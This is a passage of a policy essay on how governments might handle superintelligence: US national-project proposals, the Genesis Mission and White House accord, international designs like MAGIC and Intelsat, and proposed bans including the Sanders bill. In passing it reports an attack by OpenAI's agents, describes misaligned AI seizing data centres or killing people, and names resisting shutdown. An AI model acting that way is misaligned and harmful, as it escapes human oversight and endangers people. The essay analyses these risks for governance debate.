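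The two arguments for state involvement also conflict over secrecy. Voters can't judge a project they know nothing about, but the security argument calls for hiding most of it. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress and even the Vice President didn't know about the Manhattan Project, and says the country probably shouldn't repeat that.

### From contracts to nationalisation

"National project" can mean several arrangements. They differ most in who could stop a training run the night before it was due to start.

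| Form | Who owns the models | Who could stop a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | The companies | The companies; the government can only withhold its money |
| Joint venture or merger | A partnership of companies and the state | Its managers, under terms the state helps to set |
| 50 percent public stake | Private and public shareholders | Managers, answerable to a board on which the state has a large voice |
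| Nationalisation | The state | The official in charge |

The United States government already contracts with AI companies. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight of them to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. Under these agreements the government is a customer and doesn't control what the companies build next.

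Aschenbrenner expects something closer to a joint venture. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests that the leading laboratories might more or less "voluntarily" merge. The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon specifies what a fighter jet must do and is almost the only domestic buyer, whereas AI companies design their models for millions of customers and could survive without the Pentagon. Aschenbrenner does not rule out full nationalisation, with researchers working for the military, but doesn't think the project requires it.

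The proposed safeguards mostly copy the controls on nuclear weapons. Harris and Harris want rules like those of the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group can use superintelligence unchecked, and an economic "offramp" that would eventually pass the technology's benefits to ordinary Americans. Aschenbrenner would have the Senate confirm the project's senior officials. He would also include Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democracies, partly because allies could check how the United States used its power.

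A government would lose one of the protections Aschenbrenner relies on if AI systems replaced its officers. He trusts the state partly because generals can refuse an illegal order, and he fears a coup by a company's chief executive partly because AI will have replaced most of the employees who might refuse to help. Safeguards would therefore have to be built into the AI systems, for example by making it technically impossible to start certain operations without approval from two officials appointed by different branches of government.

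### What the United States has done

In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order to speed up science with AI, supercomputers and quantum computing. The programme, led by the Department of Energy, drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the mission's director, Darío Gil, wants to double, within a decade, the productivity of the trillion dollars the country spends on research each year. In the first year, the department received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, in fields from energy and space to health. Research teams generally keep the rights to their inventions, and the government may use the inventions.

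None of this is an attempt to build superintelligence, although the official wording can suggest that it is. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Nine days later the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announced 18 more science projects under the new name. A federal "Super Intelligence" grant may therefore pay for AI that falls far short of Bostrom's definition.

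Genesis is also small beside Aschenbrenner's plan. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry has added $2.5 billion, much of it in computing time and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and one trillion is about 200 times what the agencies have committed. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Senators proposed a ceiling of about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, and by late November Congress had not passed a 2027 budget. Gil told FedScoop that money was limiting the mission. He also disputes reports that his office was diverting other research funds to it, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission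 Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

For the companies that do aim at superintelligence, the administration chose a voluntary agreement. On the day of the renaming order, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of checks:

- internal controls on what models can do and whether they break into other systems;
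- a company team to test those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce the accord in court, and that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting without signing. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. For now, there is no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves.

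The accord now has deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to set up the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates will make it easier to see which companies have kept their promises, but they still choose their own auditors.

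On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to keep America in the lead, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force, a committee of officials that does no AI research of its own. It adopted its charter on 15 October, and its report on risks, opportunities and the government's role is due 120 days later, around 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members asked the President's science advisers for a study of AI risk and did not discuss new laws. One vice chair, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, is to build a system through which companies warn the government of hacks and other incidents.

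Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the Force will leave it mainly to industry to manage the risks. Clayton still shares much of Aschenbrenner's reasoning. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, because being second would increase the dangers from adversaries. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the Justice Department has also set up a task force, whose jobs include protecting American AI from misuse by foreign states. So the government wants to win the race and has begun to organise some protection for the companies, but it has left them to build superintelligence.

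### Could the government do it?

Aschenbrenner himself supplies much of the evidence against state competence. After Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. In 1941 an American committee spent months ignoring a British finding that an atomic bomb was feasible. The budget for Genesis suggests that Congress can still be slow to fund a project the President wants.

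Aschenbrenner replies that the government did eventually build the bomb, and that the alternative is to trust start-ups with a task they aren't equipped for either. A project's leader also doesn't need to be its best scientist. Clayton is a lawyer with no background in AI research, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was an army engineer who relied on physicists. With contracts or a joint venture, the government would keep the companies' engineers, but it would still need enough experts of its own to tell whether the contractors were right, for example when interpreting the ambiguous alignment test Aschenbrenner describes.

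The law is a lesser obstacle if Congress is willing. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War. A president who took over an AI company by decree would probably face the same challenge. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for private property it takes. But Congress has put a whole technology under state control before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of the country's nuclear material and the plants that produced it. If the government contracted with AI companies instead of taking them over, it would need little from Congress beyond funding.

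Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, objects to government control on principle. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argued that people should generally be free to try new technologies and that the authorities should deal with specific harms as they appear. On this view, central control also has a practical disadvantage. If five companies try five approaches to making a model safe and four fail, the fifth may still work. But a single project could settle on one of the four that fail, and there may be nobody outside it with the computing power to show the mistake.

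Aschenbrenner answers that private industry would get its turn after the dangerous period, just as Boeing developed long-range bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. The example only partly supports him, because Boeing remained a private company and competed with other aircraft makers throughout. Thierer's approach of dealing with harms as they appear has a larger problem, because it works only if people survive the first harm and can reverse it. That is a reasonable expectation for a faulty airliner or a bad medical chatbot, but the dispute is about whether it also holds for a machine that might seize control of its own data centres.

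### Is a takeover inevitable?

Aschenbrenner presents his main claim as a prediction that some form of government project will be under way between late 2026 and 2028, whether or not it is a good idea. He thinks officials will ignore the danger until a frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking critical systems by itself, and then act suddenly. He compares this to March 2020, when the United States went from complacency about Covid to shutdowns and trillions of dollars of emergency spending within weeks.

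The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents was a demonstration of roughly that kind, and the US government responded with a voluntary accord and a committee. A June 2026 White House fact sheet on AI innovation and security had said that the government should partner with innovators and that the administration did not pick winners. Merging the leading laboratories into one project would mean picking winners.

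This counts against Aschenbrenner, though his deadline is still two years away and he did predict that officials would react late. A worse attack could change their minds quickly. But his prediction is so loose that almost no outcome could refute it. He accepts contracts, a joint venture or nationalisation as versions of "The Project", and someone could already claim that the May agreements are its beginning. A fairer test would be whether, by the end of 2028, a government official can decide when a company trains its most capable model. No American official had that power by early December 2026, and the accord did not create it.

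Even if a takeover were certain, that would not mean the government should hurry. Aschenbrenner thinks earlier is better because officials would have time to secure the laboratories and prepare. That is a good reason to prepare, but he concedes that nobody knows whether the project would be competent. Someone who accepts his forecast but expects the project to be run badly could spend the remaining time strengthening Congress's control over it or trying to prevent it.

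In 2026 RAND, an American policy research organisation, proposed an alternative called "Freedom of Action", in which the government would keep its options open instead of committing itself to one course. The appeal is clearest for things that take a long time to build. Suppose a secure data centre takes three years and officials think there is a one-in-four chance that they will need it for a national project. If they start only once they are sure, the centre will be ready three years too late. They could instead build it now and, if they never need it, lease it to companies that also have model weights to protect. Harris and Harris also list security measures that they think are worthwhile whether or not a national project follows.

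While the government waits, however, companies keep training more capable models, and each one makes it harder to choose a slower course later. The Chinese government might also see a secure US government data centre as the start of a national project, even if the United States had not yet decided on one. To have a real choice, a government would need the power to delay a training run as well as the facilities to take one over. The United States has so far been more willing to discuss the facilities.

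## The case for one international project

An American project would give China a reason to race, and most of the people it affected would have no say in it. Supporters of an international project want several states to build superintelligence in a single joint project, as slowly as safety requires. I. J. Good suggested something similar in 1962, with the United Nations in charge.

Suppose two companies each have a model that may be unsafe, and each would spend a year studying it if the other did the same. Neither can trust the other to wait, so both release after a month. If a single international project did all such work, it could take the full year because nobody would overtake it. Supporters also extend the democratic argument for public ownership to the whole world, so that many countries would share control and benefits.

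The argument works only if nobody can secretly build superintelligence outside the project, which is hard to verify. The members must also want to go slowly, because they could rush even without a rival if they all hoped for early profits or military power.

### Five designs

The strictest design is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). It would be the only institution allowed to train models above a set amount of compute. If governments set the limit at 10²⁶ floating-point operations, for example, companies could still train models that used less. Member states would enforce the limit by monitoring and controlling the hardware. Miotti and Akash Wasil, in *Taking control* (2023), add security clearances and an isolated computer network, and argue that the global limit would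 free MAGIC's researchers from having to race anyone. The original proposal leaves aside the hardest question, whether states would agree to the limit.

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor who later chaired his government's AI safety body, described a similar "island" in the Financial Times in April 2023. Researchers would work in a facility with no connection to outside networks, and all other attempts to build what he called God-like AI would be illegal. Products could leave only once they were provably safe. Nobody knows how to prove that today's models are safe, so if the rule were taken literally, nothing might ever leave.

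"CERN for AI", named after the European particle-physics laboratory, refers to several different ideas. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, distinguishes a laboratory for AI in general from one for socially useful AI and one for safety research. He also notes reports that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, inspired by CERN. Most of these proposals would give researchers shared computers but would not restrict what companies could build.

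The research group Forethought prefers Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a model. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that a commercial body is a better model than a physics laboratory or a bomb project because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. The group's later proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, says that most of the gains come from a monopoly on developing AGI and from limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship.

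Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. He thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has far more military value than particle physics and the risk of theft is too high. He prefers to compare his proposal to the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies who paid part of the cost and got different levels of access. He admits the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

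| Design | Members | Who decides | Building outside it | Security | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | States that sign the treaty | Member states together | Illegal above a compute limit | One closed facility, isolated network | Shared fairly among members |
| The island | Left open | Left open | Illegal | Facility with no outside connection | Products sold once provably safe |
| CERN for AI | Usually European states and partners | Usually a council of members | Legal | Depends on the purpose | Shared computers, often open research |
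| Intelsat for AGI | A few democracies at first | Votes follow investment; the US has 52% | Illegal at the frontier | Strict; members share control of chips and weights | Returns to investors, incentives for outsiders to cooperate |
| Allied partnership | The US, allies and companies | The US, after consulting the others | Legal at first; the project may later get first or sole claim on chips | US sites under US security agencies | The US first, then partners |

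Belfield's partnership is closer to a national project with foreign partners than to an international project. The allies could complain or leave, but the United States would make the decisions.

Belfield ranks his proposed partnership against private and national projects on seven qualities. He puts it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, cooperation with rivals and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements. Feasibility is especially important because the partnership can't have the other six qualities unless it gets started.

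### How CERN and Intelsat worked

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone. Each member has one vote on the governing council, but its contribution depends on its national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has no more votes than a much smaller country. CERN's founding convention bars work for military requirements and requires the organisation to publish its results or make them generally available.

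Intelsat gave more power to the countries that paid more. It began in 1964 under temporary agreements, with an American company, Comsat, managing it and holding 61 percent of the votes. On important matters, Comsat also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 percent of the votes. The United States could therefore block any decision but could not make important ones alone. In 1973, permanent agreements reduced American control by limiting each member to 40 percent of the votes on the board and adding an assembly in which every state had one vote.

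The United States had a practical reason to accept partners. International telephone calls by satellite needed a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled the stations abroad. Its allies have similar leverage over AI. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. Belfield thinks that if the United States tried to build superintelligence alone, these countries could threaten to start a rival project, although the threat might not be credible because several of them depend on American troops for their defence.

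With Forethought's 52 percent of the votes, the United States' power would depend on the voting rule. Under a simple majority, it could approve any training run even if every other member objected. If approval took two-thirds of the votes, the United States would need support from members holding about 15 of the other 48 percentage points. Under either rule, the other members could approve nothing without American consent. An American government is unlikely to join a project that could outvote it on its own technology, even though 52 percent looks high for a country with about 4 percent of the world's people.

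### Why the Baruch Plan failed

The closest precedent for an international body with a monopoly on a dangerous technology is the atomic energy authority that the United States proposed in 1946, which was never created. Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the plan to the United Nations that June. Under this plan, the authority would own or manage every dangerous step, from mining uranium to producing bomb material. The American officials and scientists who had prepared the original version thought inspectors alone would fail, because a country could claim that a plant was for electricity until the day it made a bomb. If only the authority could legally run such a plant, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

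Baruch added that no country should be able to veto punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock, but only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing ones destroyed first. It also refused to give up its veto, because it expected to lose most votes in an organisation full of American allies. Nor did it want foreign officials running its industry. In July, during the negotiations, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

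The order of the steps was a serious flaw in the plan, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. A fairer plan might have failed too, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945. A treaty on superintelligence would have one advantage, since no country would have to surrender a superintelligence that nobody has built yet. But China would still be asked to stop training large models while an American-led body continued, so the problem of who gives up what first would return.

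### What would carry over

A superintelligence project could copy CERN's way of sharing costs and its permanent international staff, but not its openness, because a rival could do far more harm with a stolen model than with a paper about the Higgs boson.

Intelsat's weighted votes and temporary first agreement would also be useful. Its way of sharing benefits would need more care, because a country with unrestricted access to a superintelligence might use it to help build a second one, whereas a country that rented a satellite channel could not use it to build another satellite. The project would therefore have to sell or give away particular services, such as drug designs, and refuse some requests even from its own members.

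The Baruch Plan's proposal for international ownership of the dangerous steps fits AI fairly well, because training a frontier model needs large numbers of scarce chips. Belfield describes a further control, unavailable in 1946, in which chips would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with its own cryptographic key. If the United States, Japan and the Netherlands each held a key, any of them could block a run. Engineers would first have to develop these chips and make them hard to tamper with, even for a member that owned the building housing them and had plenty of time to try.

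### How far governments have gone

The United States and China held their first talks on AI within a round of trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, when Xi Jinping visited Washington, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Its purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

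Neither leader proposed building anything together. In *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says he expects the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release while they continue to compete. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

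Even the incident channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, the policy analyst Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. An obvious case would be an AI agent that accidentally shut down a hospital in the other country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

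Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed on minimum guardrails, but the article gives no terms. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) mentions no such agreement. In that account, Xi called for better communication about safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China had objected. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

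Britain, which will lead the G20 in 2027, has a broader proposal. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists its four aims:

- people keep control of AI systems and can step in when something goes wrong;
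- developers disclose risks and report incidents;
- independent experts check how well companies manage those risks;
- the public benefits, including through science and medicine.

The compact would set rules for the companies that build AI, so it is not a joint building project either. Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي* points out that the compact does not aim to halt development and is still only a British proposal.

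Burnham relied on a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. He accepted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord*. Even with Amodei's 90-day waits, AI could go through four rounds of improving AI before then.

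The G20 also has a competing text, the American "Carolina Principles", which advise governments against creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Ministers from every member, including China and Russia, endorsed them shortly before the September summit in Washington. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reports that the principles are non-binding and that leaders are due to adopt them formally in December. Britain could probably pursue its four aims through existing agencies without breaching the principles, but a treaty body with a monopoly on superintelligence would go against their approach.

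### Objections and replies

Many critics think an organisation of states would be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. Belfield considers voting by consensus, by simple majority and by financial contribution, and finds that each risks either causing gridlock or letting other states outvote the United States. He proposes letting the United States decide, which gives up much of the shared control that motivated an international project.

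Intelsat suggests that a joint body can at least start quickly. Its first satellite was in orbit within eight months of the temporary agreements, partly because Comsat had already ordered it. The members of an AI project could also use different rules for different decisions, for example by requiring two-thirds of the votes to start a training run but allowing any two members to pause one. If nobody else may build superintelligence, a two-year delay gives researchers two more years to study the risks. The delay is a problem without such a ban, because companies that are two years faster than a CERN for AI would build superintelligence first.

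Critics worry more about leaks. A reader who commented on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that a project with many members could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. A simple calculation supports the concern. If each of ten members independently had a 5 percent chance of sending an undetected spy, the project would have about a 40 percent chance of having at least one. The Manhattan Project had such a spy at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British team.

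Belfield answers that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies, and would run the project's security itself. The project could also split access so that no single employee or country could copy a complete model. The alternative is vulnerable too, since several companies now hold frontier models and a spy needs to get into only one of them.

A small project can keep secrets more easily but excludes more countries. Forethought and Belfield both leave China out at the start, so their designs would end the race among the members but not the race with China, which worries governments most. Belfield hopes a large lead would relieve the pressure to hurry. He also argues that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a joint project than from an American one, because the United States could not easily persuade several allies to join such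 a plan in secret. The project could also share some test results with China to reassure it.

Chinese officials might see little difference between the United States and a group of its allies. The Soviet Union was free to join Intelsat, yet in 1971 it and its allies set up a rival network, Intersputnik, even though only telephone calls and television were at stake. MAGIC is meant to avoid this by including every major power, but that would require the kind of agreement that Baruch failed to get.

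A successful project would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Its members would therefore need protection from whoever controlled the project. Forethought proposes dividing control over the chips and model weights among the members, so that no single government could take over. Belfield's plan gives members less protection, because it puts the data centres in the United States and entrusts them to American security agencies.

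Allies have a historical reason to worry about that. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but as Belfield notes, they had no part in its decisions and the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. A treaty could promise the partners more this time, but a future Congress could repeal that promise. The partners would be safer if they held a key that the chips needed to run.

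The last objection is that a joint project could bring superintelligence sooner. Belfield expects that by 2030 a training run could use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, in a data centre that would need about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. The total investment would be hundreds of billions of dollars, which even the largest companies could raise only by risking their future. If so, governments that pooled their money might pay for a dangerous training run that would otherwise have happened later or not at all.

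Belfield replies that a project with a clear lead would have time to work on safety. That is true, but the lead wouldn't make it use the time that way, and the governments paying for the data centre will want something in return. Belfield would start with a pilot project and increase the investment only if it succeeded, which would limit waste but wouldn't slow the project down. MAGIC deals with the objection more directly, because its ban would come first and its researchers would have no rival to beat. If they never found a design they trusted, development would remain halted worldwide while they continued their research.

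## The case against building it

Many people would welcome a worldwide halt even without an international laboratory. They want governments to ban everyone from building superintelligence, including companies, states and treaty organisations, but they disagree about what would justify lifting the ban.

### Never, not yet, or not by these methods

A permanent ban makes sense if no amount of research could make superintelligence acceptable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) that people can't fully control something much more intelligent than themselves, partly because they can't predict what it will do. Unpredictability alone doesn't prove this. A beginner can't predict a chess program's next move but knows its bishops will move diagonally, because programmers built in the rules. Yampolskiy's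 conclusion holds only if nobody could ever build comparable rules into a superintelligence, which is much harder to show than unpredictability.

Other supporters of a permanent ban worry about who would own a superintelligence. If it obeyed one company, better alignment would only make that company more powerful. Senator Bernie Sanders raises this concern in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, saying that a few "Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future.

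The best-known call for a conditional ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It asks for a prohibition that would last until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. More than 800 people had signed at its launch, and more than 100,000 had by the end of that year. Sanders and his allies have since used the Statement to support a bill that would halt the construction of AI data centres. The bill's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes both conditions.

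The Statement puts the burden of proof on the builder, just as drug regulation requires a company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The condition about public support would give people a say in a risk they would all bear. Both conditions are vague. The Statement doesn't say how many scientists make a consensus, or whether support in America would count as consent for people in India. Governments could start a ban before settling those questions, but they would have to settle them before lifting it.

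Yudkowsky and Soares object to how AI models are made. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that engineers write an ordinary program line by line but grow an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well. Engineers can learn from a high score how the model behaves in training, but not what it will pursue once it has far more options.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to the evolution of the human taste for sugar. Evolution favoured people who liked sweet food because it contained energy, and their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no calories. A model trained to be helpful might likewise acquire an aim that only overlaps with helpfulness. If it became a superintelligence, it could take the energy and materials it needed for that aim, and people would die as a side effect or be killed because they might interfere. They also argue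 that developers would get no second attempt. They conclude that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, which leaves open whether people could build one safely some other way.

The evidence supports the early steps of this argument better than the later ones. The July attack by OpenAI's agents shows that training can produce behavior that developers neither wanted nor foresaw, though current models do what their users want most of the time. No experiment can show that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. That claim depends on reasoning about how much power such a machine could gain and how little it would leave for people as it pursued its aims.

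### What to build instead

Bengio thinks the main danger comes from agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would propose theories that fit the available data and estimate how likely each is to be true. Another would answer questions by weighing all the theories together.

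Suppose a doctor asks whether a new drug will damage a patient's liver. The risk is 10 percent under one theory, which has a 70 percent chance of being right, and 40 percent under a rival theory, which has a 30 percent chance. The combined risk is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 40, or 19 percent. A system that reported only the likelier theory would give 10 percent, understating the risk by almost half. The Scientist AI could also suggest which experiment would best distinguish between the two theories, and human scientists would decide whether to run it.

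Bengio also wants to use the Scientist AI as a guard on other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if the estimate was above a set limit. In 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the design. The paper is a research plan, so it can't show that a system without goals would match agents at scientific work.

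The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, offers a broader alternative in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks AI is most dangerous when it combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and wants developers to build "tool AI" that lacks at least one of them. A self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. AlphaFold is extremely good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but that is its only task and it runs only when a scientist gives it a protein. It earned its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and biologists already use its predictions to look for new drugs.

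The obvious objection is that people can turn tools into agents. Within weeks of GPT-4's release in 2023, programmers built Auto-GPT, which repeatedly prompted the model for the next step and carried it out. Someone could do the same with a Scientist AI by asking which action would most likely make them rich. Companies would have a reason to try, because an assistant that can book a flight is more useful than one that can only recommend one.

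Bengio would control access and have the system refuse questions whose answers would probably lead to harm. Aguirre would cap the compute used to train and run models, and make developers legally liable for harm from systems that combine all three qualities. These measures could work while a model stays on its developer's computers. But if someone steals or publishes the weights, anyone with enough chips can remove the refusals and add the loop. A policy of building only tools therefore needs much of the same policing as a ban.

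### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill with the same aim that month, but neither bill has become law.

The American bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to the sponsors' press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill defines superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

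The bill would also pause work on "advanced AI", defined as any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. With advice from experts, the department would monitor frontier models and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

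An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, though the sponsors' summaries don't define it. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

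The bill's sponsors say they are holding the companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI both said in 2025 that they would halt development if they could no longer operate a system safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Some of the companies' staff support the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

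One weakness is the condition for ending the pause. A president who opposed the law could quickly staff the department with people who would write weak rules. But if the Senate refused to confirm the department's leaders, a pause that Congress meant to be temporary could last for years.

The bill has not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. On 2 December Sanders declared AI a national emergency on the Senate floor, although only the president has the power to do so. He plans to reintroduce the bill in January. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, notes that Democrats will then control both chambers and that Sanders is due to chair the committee on health, education and labour. He could hold hearings there, but if the Senate again referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, that committee would control it. Curi (2026), in *Bernie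 Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, reports that the idea is gaining support among rising progressives, such as Michigan's senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed.

Trump could veto the bill to ban superintelligence, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. He told the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. So the bill is unlikely to become law before 2029, unless a worse accident changes many votes.

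### Would Astra be illegal?

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Brockman said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI, which makes it a good test of the definition.

Suppose the new department tests Astra on 20 kinds of mental work, from tax law to planning a kitchen, and Astra beats the average adult on 15 of them but the best specialists on only 4. If "human cognitive performance" refers to the average adult, Astra exceeds it in most domains and is therefore a superintelligence, so OpenAI must stop offering it and the department must supervise its destruction. If the phrase refers to the best specialists, Astra is legal. The sponsors' summaries don't specify which people the department should use for comparison or how it should divide up the domains.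 A regulator who counted algebra, geometry and statistics separately could get a different result.

The earlier draft was stricter. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. It might have covered a system that beat specialists at 4 out of 20 kinds of work.

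Even the later wording is much easier to meet than Bostrom's definition and is closer to what OpenAI told the court it means by AGI. The bill could therefore outlaw OpenAI's founding goal. It could perhaps also outlaw a successful Scientist AI, which would have no goals but might answer most questions better than people can.

The department would struggle to apply the other half of the definition, because nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists and regulators can't reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, according to Common Dreams. They were criticising Amodei's plan to regulate models case by case, which they feared would give companies a stamp of approval for dangerous work. But the Sanders bill has the same problem whenever the department has to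 judge a model's abilities.

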